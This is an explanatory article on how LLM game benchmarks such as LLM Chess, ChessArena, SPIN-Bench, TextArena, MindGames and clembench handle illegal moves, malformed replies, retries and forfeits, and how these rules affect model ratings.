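Saplin's benchmark uses chess to test how well models reason and follow instructions over a long task. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, he told a critical reader that he was not interested in whether a model plays well.

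### How a turn works

The harness starts a new conversation at every turn, so the model has no record of the earlier moves or its earlier reasoning. The opening prompt describes the model as a professional chess player with the black pieces and gives it three actions to choose from. The model can request the board, which the harness draws with chess symbols, or a list of the legal moves in UCI notation. It can also make a move, which ends the turn if the move is legal.

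A careful model uses three exchanges with the harness to request the board, request the list of legal moves and make its move. It may skip either request, but the opening prompt doesn't include the position, so a model that moves immediately is guessing. The list doesn't mark which moves give checkmate, so in the endgame from the first section, the winning move would appear only as f5h5 among 14 other moves.

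A model loses the game if, on a single turn, it uses ten exchanges without making a move or fails three times to give a valid action or a legal move. Kolasani and colleagues first describe the second limit as three attempts per exchange, which, taken literally, would allow two rejected replies in each of ten exchanges, or 20 on a single turn. But their error analysis describes a stricter rule, under which the game ends once the model has given more than two faulty replies. An older README (the guide that accompanies the project's code) likewise puts the loss at the third mistake in the conversation. A model therefore almost certainly gets two retries per turn, one fewer than in Game Arena, and illegal moves and malformed replies count towards the same limit.

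After a malformed reply, the harness sends a message that the action is invalid and repeats the three options. After an illegal move, it sends an error that begins "Failed to make move: illegal uci: 'b6c5'" and ends with the position in FEN.

In that example from the paper, b6 holds a white knight, so Black was trying to move one of White's pieces, and in a way that knights cannot move. Black's own knight stood on e6 and could legally have gone to c5, so the model may have written the wrong starting square. The error message does not identify the mistake, but a model can find it by reading the FEN.

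This is diagnostic feedback, and it includes the FEN, which the model could not get by asking. Unlike the drawn board, FEN shows whether a player may still castle or capture en passant. A model can also request the list of legal moves after a rejection and copy a move from it, so a legal second attempt is even weaker evidence of rule knowledge in LLM Chess than in Game Arena.

### Thirty games against random moves

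Each model first plays 30 games as Black against a program that plays random legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues chose such a weak opponent to test whether a model can finish a game at all. A game ends in a draw after 100 moves by each side.

They score the results with a figure called Win/Loss:

Win/Loss = ½ × (wins − losses) / games + ½

DeepSeek-R1, for example, won 7 games, lost 18 and drew 5, so its Win/Loss is ½ × (7 − 18)/30 + ½, or 31.7%. Despite the name, this is the usual chess score, with a draw worth half a point. Seven wins and 5 draws make 9.5 points out of 30.

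The table shows selected results as percentages of games. An instruction failure is a loss caused by either of the two limits. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Model | Won | Drawn | Checkmated | Instruction failure | Win/Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| o3 (low) | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
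| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 3.3 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| o3-mini (low) | 10.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 3.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 90.0 | 3.3 |

On average, instruction failures ended 71.9% of games for models without a separate reasoning stage and 24.4% for reasoning models. The random mover checkmated the non-reasoning models in 2.8% of games and never checkmated the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games, none of them by checkmate.

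Kolasani and colleagues attribute the two averages to the 44 models that scored above zero, but their detailed results match those averages only if they also include 35 models that scored exactly zero, all of which lost every game through instruction failures. Among the 44 alone, the averages are about 41% for non-reasoning models and 9% for reasoning models. Non-reasoning models still failed more often, but a typical model that could play at all failed much less often than the published averages indicate.

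### How drawing every game beats winning some

Qwen2.5-Max won no games, yet it ranks well above DeepSeek-R1, which won seven. Qwen2.5-Max kept making legal moves until the game reached the limit of 200 moves, counting both sides, and received half a point each time. Its games averaged 197 moves. A player choosing moves at random would score about 50% against the benchmark's random opponent, so a Win/Loss of 48.3% is what one would expect from a model that knows nothing about chess except which moves are legal, and the model can get a list of those on request.

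If DeepSeek-R1 had drawn the 18 games it forfeited, it would have scored 61.7% and ranked above Qwen2.5-Max. An experiment by Kolasani and colleagues suggests this figure is realistic. They combined DeepSeek-R1 with two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and had another GPT-4.1 model turn the three suggestions into one reply. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%. A similar combination with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.9%, compared with 41.9% for Gemini alone. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rarely win alone, so most of the chess strength probably came from the reasoning models, which had been losing points because they could not follow the format.

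The scoring is defensible if the aim is to measure both skills together, since a program that fails at most of its tasks is not very useful, even if it does the rest well. But a single score doesn't show which skill is missing. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the project's public ranking, therefore also reports Game Duration, the share of the maximum game length that a model completes before its mistakes interrupt the game. A score of 100% means that mistakes interrupted none of its games. The leaderboard plots Game Duration against a win rate that ignores technical losses. In that plot, Qwen2.5-Max would be reliable but weak, and DeepSeek-R1 stronger but unreliable.

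Saplin's first ranking favoured persistence even more. None of the 13 models he tested in 2024 beat the random mover, so he ranked them by draws. GPT-4 Turbo came first, drawing 93% of its games.

### Most of the mistakes were not illegal moves

An instruction failure often has little to do with whether a model knows the rules of chess. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted an average of 123 malformed replies and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves, so about three in five mistakes were replies in which the harness found no valid action. In these replies, the models often wrote long answers without settling on one of the three commands.

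Other models gave valid replies but lost because they never made a move. Claude 3 Haiku used up all ten exchanges in 27 of its 30 games. Such models typically ask for the board, then the list of legal moves, then the board again. Claude 3 Haiku scored zero, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost all its games by making three mistakes on one turn. The published loss categories combine third illegal moves with third malformed replies, so the number of games lost because of illegal moves can't be determined from them.

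The remaining mistakes are harder to excuse than illegal moves in other benchmarks, because some models chose an illegal move even though they had the full list of legal ones. Saplin found a game in which a model played well enough to reach move 74 but then could not pick a move from a list of about ten. He suspects, but did not test, that the model had rarely seen the codes for those legal moves in training and so wrote a more familiar code that looked similar. A model that fails this way may know how every piece moves but be unable to copy an unusual four-character code.

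Models that play legal moves can still play badly. Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the position before and after each move, and counted a move as a blunder if it cut the model's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31% of its moves, while o4-mini at medium effort did so on 4%. These figures cover only the moves that reached the board, so they measure quality of play separately from the ability to give a legal reply.

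### Ratings from games against an engine

The strongest models soon beat the random mover in nearly every game. For those models, the researchers added Dragon 1, a Komodo chess engine with adjustable skill levels. Level 1 corresponds to a rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points.

Kolasani and colleagues treat these engine ratings as fixed and fit each model's rating to its results in the usual way. They then add 35 points because the models always play Black, and White has a small advantage. At low reasoning effort, o3 had the highest rating of the models they tested, 758, compared with 611 for the average chess.com player. The random mover, which also played the engine, was rated −122.

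A single rating does not describe o3's results well. At 758, it should have scored about 94% against level 1 and 46% against level 5, but it scored 82% and 72%. Against level 10, it scored 3%. Grok 3 Mini's results also fell more slowly across the first five levels than the formula predicts. The engine's lower levels may be closer together than their official ratings imply, at least for opponents of this kind. The rating is therefore a better guide to the order of the models than to their strength relative to human players.

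Timeouts also complicate the ratings. When an OpenAI model took more than ten minutes to reply, the harness ended the game without a retry. The researchers excluded timed-out games against the random mover because they wanted to study the models' behaviour. They say they counted timeouts against the engine as losses, reasoning that a player who fails to move in time should lose. They suspect that OpenAI's servers were partly responsible for the timeouts.

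The ratings appear to leave out timeouts, judging by the published game counts. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini started 33 games against level 1 and timed out in 6, and the results used for its rating include 27 games. Against level 2, it started 30 and timed out in 8, and the results include 22. The counts for o3-mini at high effort also differ by the number of timeouts. Applying the paper's method to the listed games gives o4-mini a rating of about 408. Counting its 14 timeouts as losses would lower that to about 316.

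Even when the limit was raised to 60 minutes per reply, o4-mini timed out in four of six games, so a tight deadline does not fully explain these losses. Losing on time doesn't show whether the model knows the rules of chess, but it can change the model's rating by almost as much as a whole engine level.

The public leaderboard combines games against the engine with games against the random mover, whose rating comes from playing the engine. Models have improved greatly since the paper's experiments. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.5 at medium effort took first place in late May 2026 with a rating of 1532, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1511. The two are nearly equal, since a 21-point gap gives GPT-5.5 an expected score of 53%.

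GPT-5.5 does far worse on chessbenchllm than on LLM Chess. Its high-effort version is rated 378 on chessbenchllm, slightly below the random mover, while its medium-effort version is more than 1,600 points above the random mover on LLM Chess. The leaderboards use different rating scales, but both include the random mover, so the difference in scale alone cannot explain why GPT-5.5 is rated above it on only one.

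The rules for illegal moves probably explain much of the difference. LLM Chess offers a list of legal moves and allows two mistakes on every turn, whereas chessbenchllm allows only one mistake in the whole game. A model that gives 97% legal moves will often exceed chessbenchllm's limit but almost never LLM Chess's. The prompts, reasoning settings and opponents also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

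### What changes when the harness supplies everything

Kolasani and colleagues tested their design by changing one part of it at a time. They had o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low effort, each play 30 games against the random mover in every version.

| Version | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
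| Board and legal moves in the prompt, move as the only action | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

Both models scored higher when the harness put the board and the list of legal moves in the prompt, instead of making them request each one, and left moving as the only action. The score rose from 73.3% to 96.7% for o4-mini and from 61.7% to 71.7% for Grok 3 Mini. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble deciding which actions they need.

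Forfeits can't explain these gains, because neither model lost a game through an instruction failure in the larger set of default games (74 for o4-mini and 52 for Grok 3 Mini). They dropped nearly all their points in draws. o4-mini reached the move limit in 28% of its games and stalemated in another 18%. Supplying the information must therefore have helped o4-mini win games that it would otherwise have drawn.

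One possible reason is that a model in the default version can look at only the list of legal moves, not the board, and then play a move without knowing what it does. Counting how often each model asked for the board in these games would show whether this happened. If it did, offering the list on request can make a model look good at following the rules while weakening its play.

When LLM Chess removes the list of legal moves, it also replaces the drawn board with FEN, to show castling and en passant rights. Comparing this version with the default therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the list. In the main text's comparison, Grok 3 Mini did worse without the list, while o4-mini improved by about ten points. The paper suggests that some models do better when they rely on their own reasoning.

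Switching to FEN raised o4-mini's score from 73.3% to 95.0% with the list of legal moves still available. The proper comparison is therefore between the two FEN versions, with and without the list, as the paper's appendix recognises. Removing the list lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0% to 86.7% and Grok 3 Mini's from 63.3% to 36.7%.

The score for o4-mini fell by only 2.5 points in 30 games, which could easily be chance. Grok 3 Mini fell from 19 points to 11, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The safest conclusion is that Grok 3 Mini depended heavily on the list and o4-mini depended on it little, if at all. The results give no evidence that removing the list helps a model.

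The paper does not break down the losses by cause in the version without a list of legal moves. Grok 3 Mini presumably lost many of those games through illegal moves, because the random mover had hardly ever checkmated it in the default version. If so, its knowledge of the rules was poor, even though it had forfeited no games with the list available.

Adding the earlier moves cut o4-mini's blunders from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%, but raised its score by only 3.4 points. A random opponent punishes few blunders, so Win/Loss is a rough measure of play at this level.

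### Whether a benchmark should supply the legal moves

Kolasani and colleagues let models request a list of legal moves because they thought the models of the time could not play consistently without it. Most would have failed early and ended up indistinguishable at the bottom of the ranking.

The lower end of chessbenchllm, where many models forfeit within a few moves, partly supports them. But the list of legal moves did not prevent the same problem on LLM Chess, where 35 models share a score of zero. A list helps models that do not know which moves are legal, but not models that cannot produce a valid command.

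The main objection to offering a list of legal moves is that a model can copy from it even if it can't work out which moves are legal. Grok 3 Mini may have done this, since it appeared less able to follow the rules without the list. The 2025 benchmark *ChessArena* also reports results with and without a list.

Saplin would presumably answer that the benchmark was never meant to test rule knowledge. If the aim is to find out whether a model can use the tools it has been given, the list is part of the task, and a model that ignores it or miscopies from it has failed in a relevant way. This is a good defence of the list, but it limits what the results can support. A high score on LLM Chess is evidence that a model can handle a long series of simple exchanges and choose well among known options, but not that it could have found those options itself.

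The practical reason for supplying legal moves has also become weaker for the best models. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro gets no list and needs fewer than 0.2 retries per game. Such a model can finish its games without a list, although some weaker models still need one.

LLM Chess provides the list of legal moves only on request, so its logs could be more informative about rule knowledge than its scores. The harness records how often a model asks for the list, and Kolasani and colleagues have released the games. If the logs show the requests turn by turn, a researcher could calculate how often a model's first attempt was legal on turns when it had not asked for the list and so had to find a legal move itself. This rate would still overstate the rule knowledge of a model that asks only when it is unsure, because it would exclude the hardest positions.

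## ChessArena and SPIN-Bench: illegal moves counted apart from lost games

A benchmark can report how often a model breaks the rules separately from how often it loses a game for doing so. *ChessArena*, a chess benchmark from September 2025, revised in December, does this in unusual detail. Its tables have separate columns for malformed replies, illegal moves and forfeits, and several models play both with and without a list of legal moves. The models are now more than a year old, so the figures are more useful for understanding the rule on illegal moves than for judging what current models can do.

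### Four modes and five retries

The models play each other, a random mover, and Maia-1100, which plays like a human amateur. There are four modes. In bullet, a model must give its move without visible reasoning, and the harness rejects any reply that includes it. Blitz is meant for models without a separate reasoning stage, and reasoning is optional. Standard is for reasoning models. In these three modes, the prompt includes the position in FEN and the last ten moves. In blindfold, the model sees only the moves, presented as a long conversation, and must work out the position itself.

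After a failed reply, the harness gives the model an instruction and lets it try again, up to five times. If the model still hasn't given a legal move, it forfeits. The limit must apply to each turn rather than the whole game, though this isn't stated in the rule. In standard mode, OpenAI's o3 made about 19 moves per game and had about 21 replies rejected, and a limit of five retries per game would have ended those games far sooner.

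The ratings use Glicko, the simpler predecessor of chessbenchllm's Glicko-2. The main leaderboard generally shows only players whose rating deviation has fallen to 100 or less, which takes about 30 games. To lower the deviation quickly, the program pairs players with opponents whose ratings are similar and well established. The scale is internal to the benchmark. Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on Lichess but 2220 here.

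### What happens when the list is taken away

The table gives each kind of reply as a percentage of all replies, including retries. The last column shows how many games the model lost by forfeit.

| Model and mode | Legal-move list | Malformed | Illegal | Legal | Rating | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, blitz | yes | 5.0 | 1.6 | 93.4 | 1686 | 12 of 182 |
| GPT-4.1, blitz | no | 9.8 | 18.4 | 71.8 | 1623 | 34 of 106 |
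| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | yes | 2.1 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 1830 | 0 of 60 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | no | 16.9 | 8.7 | 74.4 | 1743 | 9 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | yes | 31.8 | 0.5 | 67.7 | 1819 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | no | 38.5 | 9.2 | 52.3 | 1616 | 11 of 28 |
| o3, standard | no | 51.1 | 1.6 | 47.3 | 1948 | 6 of 28 |

With the list of legal moves, 1.6% of GPT-4.1's replies were illegal moves. Without it, 18.4% of all replies were illegal moves, or about one in five of those that contained a readable move. The low rate with the list therefore mostly shows that GPT-4.1 can copy a move from it.

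For Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, the share of legal replies fell from 97.6% to 74.4%. Malformed replies account for nearly two thirds of the drop, having risen by 14.8 percentage points, while illegal moves rose by 8.4. A benchmark that reported only the share of legal replies would make the whole drop look like a failure to apply the rules.

One possible reason is that the model reasons for longer without a list of legal moves. The researchers saw this in models without a reasoning stage, which often answered at once when given the list but worked through several candidate moves when they didn't have it. Reasoning models had a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, so a reply with longer reasoning could be cut off before it gave a move. The paper does not test this explanation.

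In a separate test of 200 positions, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking had to identify the piece on a given square and list all of that piece's legal moves. It scored 99.9% on both precision (the share of its listed moves that were legal) and recall (the share of legal moves that it listed). Yet in games where it wasn't given a list of legal moves, about one in ten of its readable moves was illegal. Listing one piece's legal moves is evidently easier than following the rules while also looking for a good move.

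Forfeits rose much more than would be expected from the error rates. Without the list, 28.2% of GPT-4.1's replies failed. If each reply had failed independently at that rate, all six attempts would have failed on about one turn in 2,000, and fewer than 1% of its games would have ended in a forfeit. In fact, 32% did. So once GPT-4.1 fails in a position, it must be likely to fail there again. GPT-4.1 also ran at a low temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and a low setting makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong answer.

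Malformed replies seem easier to correct than illegal moves. With the list of legal moves, about 31% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were malformed, but neither model forfeited any of their combined 72 games. Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro's malformed replies rose only modestly, but its illegal moves rose from 0.5% to 9.2% and it forfeited 11 of 28 games.

The ratings changed less than the forfeits did. GPT-4.1 was rated only 63 points lower without the list, and the intervals for the two ratings overlap. It won 63% of its games without the list, compared with 30% with it, because 53 of its 67 wins were forfeits by opponents. The win rates are not comparable because GPT-4.1 faced different opponents in the two conditions, but the rating calculation corrects for the strength of the opponents.

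The list may also make some models play worse. On 1,008 chess puzzles, GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% with the list and 15.9% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0% with it and 19.9% without it. LLM Chess had tested two models and found no evidence of such a gain from removing the list. Weaker models needed the list. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model the researchers trained on chess, solved 10.5% with it and 3.4% without it.

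### How o3 came second with half its replies malformed

o3 ranked second, behind only Maia-1100, although more than half of its replies were malformed. It played without the list, and 96.7% of its readable moves were legal. In a separate test of single moves in 1,000 positions, also without the list, its legal rate was 98.0%. The malformed replies therefore say almost nothing about whether o3 knew the rules.

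*ChessArena* attributes the malformed replies to the wrong output format, without giving a more specific cause, and adds that reasoning models often got the format right on a later attempt. o3 could follow the format, since only 7.4% of its replies in blindfold mode were malformed. Blindfold games presumably require more reasoning, so the token limit is not an obvious explanation. Samples of the rejected replies would help show whether the fault lay with the model, the parser or the connection between them.

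Under this rule, a malformed reply uses up only one of six attempts. If o3's replies had failed independently of one another, it would have used up all six on about 2% of turns and forfeited roughly a third of its games. It actually forfeited 6 of 28. By the same calculation, it would have forfeited practically every game if it had been allowed only one retry per turn.

When o3 made a legal move, it was usually a good one. Stockfish ranked 78.6% of its legal moves among the top three in the position, compared with 51.4% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking. o3 won 15 games and lost 13, but eight of the losses were to Maia-1100, which won all 44 of its games. Against its other opponents, o3 won 15 of 20. However, eight of those wins were forfeits, and o3's rating interval of 1793 to 2101 overlaps those of the next two models, so its second place is not secure.

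### What the forfeit columns add

Of the 1,218 games, 31.1% ended because a model could not produce a legal move, and only 25.2% ended in checkmate. The random mover won 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit, and 13 model entries rank below it. In blindfold mode, o3 won all 16 of its games, 15 of them by forfeit, but its rating was only 1636, and the rating deviation was too large for the main leaderboard.

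The forfeit columns are useful but incomplete. Every forfeit has a winner and a loser, so the totals should match, but the table of wins lists 353 forfeits and the table of losses lists 184. Some losing players may be missing from the table of losses. Some losses also seem to be in the wrong column, because that table lists 339 losses by checkmate, but only about 307 games (25.2%) ended that way. Some models may therefore have forfeited more games than the table shows.

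In *ChessArena*, illegal moves fell from 5.4% of replies in the first 40 moves, counting both sides, to less than 2% after move 80. In Game Arena, by contrast, most errors in games with many retries came in the second half. *ChessArena* suggests that endgames are easier because there are fewer pieces. But the models that make the most illegal moves have often forfeited before the endgame, which would lower the late error rate even if no model improved. Comparing early and late errors only in games that lasted beyond move 80 would remove this effect.

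### SPIN-Bench: a list and ten retries

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets an even more generous rule. A model may retry up to ten times after illegal moves, which most naturally reads as a limit per turn, and loses automatically if it exceeds that limit. The harness gives the model the current position, the relevant history and a list of legal moves. The benchmark covers planning problems, the card game Hanabi, the negotiation game Diplomacy and three board games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess.

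Yao and colleagues found that illegal moves were a minor problem in the simpler games but more common in chess. They infer that complex games demand better rule comprehension. That is hard to conclude from these games because the model is given a list of legal moves. The chess list is much longer than the tic-tac-toe list and contains many similar codes, so copying errors could explain some of the difference.

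Because models get so many retries, a benchmark needs to report both the share of games a model loses through illegal moves and the average number of illegal moves it makes per turn. A model that has a high average but loses few games this way usually corrects itself before it runs out of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 did this in ChessArena, which also counts malformed replies as illegal moves. When given the list of legal moves, it had nearly one reply rejected for every two legal moves but forfeited none of its 54 games.

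The two figures show that the model recovered, but not whether it understood its mistake, used trial and error, or copied more carefully from the list.

Under such a rule, the win rate shows very little about legality. Suppose a model plays 40 turns per game and each reply has the same independent chance of being illegal. It forfeits a game only if 11 replies on one turn are illegal. If 30% of its replies are illegal, it forfeits fewer than one game in 10,000. If half are illegal, it makes about one illegal move per turn but still forfeits only 2% of its games. It forfeits 55% of its games only when 70% of its replies are illegal.

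Retries do not help a model that keeps repeating the same illegal move. If this happens on 1% of turns and the model plays legal moves on the rest, it forfeits about a third of its 40-turn games. With a generous retry limit, models therefore forfeit mainly because of errors they cannot correct.

The chess ratings in SPIN-Bench may include some of these failures. Every model starts at 1000 on an internal Elo scale. In tic-tac-toe, the models finish between 829 and 1263, but in chess they range from 243 for Mistral 7B to 1395 for o1-preview. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B are also below 500 in chess. It is impossible to tell from the ratings whether these three models play chess extremely badly or fail to copy a legal move 11 times in a row.

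### Consecutive errors and running totals

A cap on consecutive errors usually amounts to a per-turn cap. A running total, or cumulative cap, counts every error in the game.

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) describes a leaderboard for seven models and a random player competing at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku (five in a row on a 15-by-15 board). After an invalid move, the harness quoted the reply back with the reason for rejecting it, such as "Already Taken". It also gave the number of invalid moves so far and how many more would bring disqualification, which suggests a running total. A model was disqualified if it made more than three invalid moves in tic-tac-toe, six in Connect Four or 15 in Gomoku.

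The results do not fit a running total, however. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 13.49 invalid moves per game when the prompt showed the Connect Four board as a text drawing, but under a running total, its seventh invalid move would have ended the game. Even if the average includes the opponent's errors, the two players together could have made at most 13 per game. The count probably reset after each valid move, or the harness applied a higher limit than the paper gives.

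The table shows the chance that a player who needs 20 valid moves in Connect Four is disqualified for making more than six errors, assuming that each reply fails independently.

| Share of replies that fail | Six in a row allowed | Six per game allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 70% |
| 50% | 14% | 99.5% |

A model that makes errors in 30% of its replies usually forfeits under a cap on total errors per game, but almost never under a cap on consecutive errors. A cap on the total penalises frequent errors even when the model corrects each one. It also penalises long games, because they give the model more turns on which to make errors.

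The leaderboard records disqualifications separately from ordinary wins. In some Gomoku games, the prompt showed the board as an image. According to the published results, 140 of the 150 image games between language models ended in disqualification. If the leaderboard had counted these as wins for the opponent, its ranking would mostly have shown which model lasted longer before exceeding the limit.

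Topsakal and colleagues also separate invalid moves by reason. They found no moves outside the board, and only two models replied in the wrong format. The other invalid moves were attempts to play where there was no free space. The prompt states the simple rule against this, so these errors suggest much more strongly that a model misread the board than that it did not know the rules.

GPT-4 Turbo's results support this reading. When the Connect Four prompt listed the occupied squares as coordinates, the harness disqualified the model in at most 5 of its 70 games. When the prompt showed the board as a text drawing instead, with the same limit and no other changes, the harness disqualified it in about 83% of its games as first player and 69% as second.

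## TextArena, clembench and AutoHarness: rule-breaking across many text games

TextArena is an open-source collection of text games in which language models play each other and human visitors. It includes chess, poker, sudoku, word games and negotiations. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a first release of more than 57 games, which had grown to 74 by publication. Each game's programmer decides what happens when a player breaks its rules, because no single rule for illegal moves would suit all the games.

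### How TextArena flags an invalid move

TextArena uses the term "invalid move" for both illegal moves and malformed replies. According to TextArena's guide *Create a Game*, each game has a function that checks every reply. If a reply fails the check, the function calls `set_invalid_move` with the player's number and a reason. The consequence can range from a warning to the loss of the game.

The reason given for an invalid move doesn't always explain what was wrong with it. In the guide's general example, the reason is just "Invalid move." In its negotiation game, when a player agrees to a trade without having enough resources, the reason is "Trade cannot be completed due to insufficient resources." A model may therefore get useful feedback in one TextArena game and almost none in another.

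The guide sets no standard retry cap, but one retry seems to be common. In the MindGames competition, which used TextArena's games, a player lost a game of Colonel Blotto after two invalid replies in a row. The cap counts consecutive failures, not the total for the game.

TextArena's chess normally gives players a list of legal moves. Lou and colleagues reproduce its opening prompt, which lists all 20 of White's possible first moves. A model forfeits only after failing twice in a row to copy a move from the list into the required square brackets.

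Each player receives a reward at the end of a game, typically 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The rewards are the same whether the game ends by forfeit or checkmate. The leaderboard updates ratings with TrueSkill, a system that also handles teams and games with more than two players. TrueSkill represents a player's skill as a bell curve with a starting mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. An unexpected result shifts the mean more than an expected one, and the curve usually narrows as the player finishes more games.

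### Why one rating cannot separate skill from rule-following

Guertler and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend both on how well a model plays and on how well it understands the rules and format. They note, for example, that reasoning models sometimes reveal their cards or secret roles during a game. Such a reply may break no rule but can still lose the game.

The two abilities cannot be recovered from a single rating. Suppose a model forfeits a fraction f of its games, wins a fraction w of the rest, and never draws. If its opponent never forfeits, its score is

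s = (1 − f) × w

A model that never forfeits and wins 45% of its games gets the same score, 0.45, as an error-prone model that forfeits 40% of its games and wins 75% of the rest. More games against the same opponent would make the two ratings more certain, but they would still be about the same.

The two models no longer tie when their opponents change, and which one ranks higher depends on whom they play. By the Elo formula from the first section, the careful model would score about 21% against an opponent rated 200 points higher, and the error-prone model about 29%, assuming it still forfeits 40% of its games. Against an opponent rated 200 points lower, the careful model would score 72% and the error-prone model 54%, because forfeits cap its score at 60%.

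TextArena also converts its ratings into a profile of skills such as bluffing and spatial thinking. It tags each game with up to five skills, and a model's score for a skill is a weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag. Chess counts towards strategic planning, spatial thinking, pattern recognition, logical reasoning and memory. A model that repeatedly omits the square brackets in chess would therefore appear weaker at all five.

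### MindGames: four games with four rules

MindGames, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, attracted 944 agents from 76 teams. An agent is a language model plus any programming its team added. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports the errors in unusual detail. The table shows the rule for each game and the share of final-stage games with at least one recorded error.

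| Game | Players | What follows an invalid reply | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | One retry; a second invalid reply in a row loses the game | 8.5% |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | No retry; the harness plays "cooperate" instead | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | An illegal clue ends the game at once; other faulty replies can cost the turn | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | In a vote, one retry and then elimination; the harness silently corrects invalid doctor and detective actions | 50.3% |

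The Prisoner's Dilemma has a zero because the harness turns any invalid decision into a valid one. Guertler and Cheng (2025), in *MindGames (NeurIPS 2025 Competition)*, had already noted that this game has almost no invalid moves. The published logs contain the models' original replies, so a researcher could still count the invalid decisions.

The types of error also differ between games. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides 20 units among three battlefields. Allocating more than 20 is illegal, but about 90% of the failures in the final were malformed replies. In Secret Mafia, about 80% were malformed replies. In Codenames, the spymaster gives a teammate a one-word clue, which may not be a word on the board. All 339 recorded errors in that game were illegal clues, so of these three games, only Codenames mainly tested whether agents followed a rule of the game.

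Error rates fell between the open first stage and the final, from 85.4% to 38.6% in Codenames and from 16.5% to 8.5% in Colonel Blotto. Some of the fall comes from selection, because only the top qualifying teams reached the final, but teams also improved their agents over the summer.

### Who won because someone else failed

Forfeits strongly affected some results. In the division for small open models, team Odyssean's Colonel Blotto agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games. The other four ranked agents received one, two, three and 71 forfeits from opponents, also 77 in total, so almost certainly all of them came from Odyssean's agent.

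Team Corleone's agent, which received 71 forfeits, won 73 of its 183 games (39.9%). If every forfeit counted as a win, it won only two of the 112 games that ended normally. Its overall win rate looks close to the 48.1% of the agent ranked above it, which received only three forfeits.

TrueSkill mostly avoided this mistake. Beating an opponent with a very low rating adds little to the winner's rating, and Corleone's agent ended on 17.4, well below the 29.8 of the agent above it. A rating system can discount forfeits this way when they come from one very weak agent, but not when a capable agent forfeits occasionally, because those games look like ordinary upsets.

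Without this agent's 79 games, the share of Colonel Blotto games with an error would fall from 8.5% to about 3.5%.

In team games, a forfeit can also hurt players who did nothing wrong. In Codenames, an illegal clue loses the game for both teammates. For the Codenames agent from the team In2AI, Wang and colleagues list 31 clean games, 4 that ended through its own error and 34 that ended through an "opponent's" error. These counts add up to all 69 of its games, and the counts for the other four agents also match their totals. The "opponent" column must therefore include errors by the agent's own teammate, unless no teammate ever gave an illegal clue. If all agents were equally prone to errors, about a third of the 34 would be losses caused by a teammate.

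Secret Mafia has the most serious problem with errors. The top agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129, and 61 of the games ended because of them. Failed games lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game lasts eight to twelve. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly measures which agents survive other agents' errors.

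They propose a simple test for other arenas. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length, the ranking should not count as evidence of strategic skill. These thresholds come from only four games, but a benchmark could easily publish both numbers. The length of failed games matters because a forfeit on the second turn leaves almost no play to judge, unlike one on the last turn of a long game.

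Wang and colleagues also recommend that future benchmarks report the forfeits by each model and by its opponents next to the ratings. Their reference set, a group of agents from the final that a new agent can play offline, counts these forfeits automatically.

### clembench: aborted games as a separate number

clembench, which Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues introduced in 2023 with five two-player conversation games, separates the two abilities in its scoring. If a model breaks the rules of an episode (one complete run of a game), the harness aborts it. The episode then counts as unplayed instead of lost. The benchmark calculates

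share played = 100 × episodes played to the end / all episodes

quality = average score, from 0 to 100, in the episodes played to the end

clemscore = share played × quality / 100

A model can play an episode to the end and still do badly, for example by never guessing the hidden word. That lowers its quality score but not the share of episodes it plays to the end.

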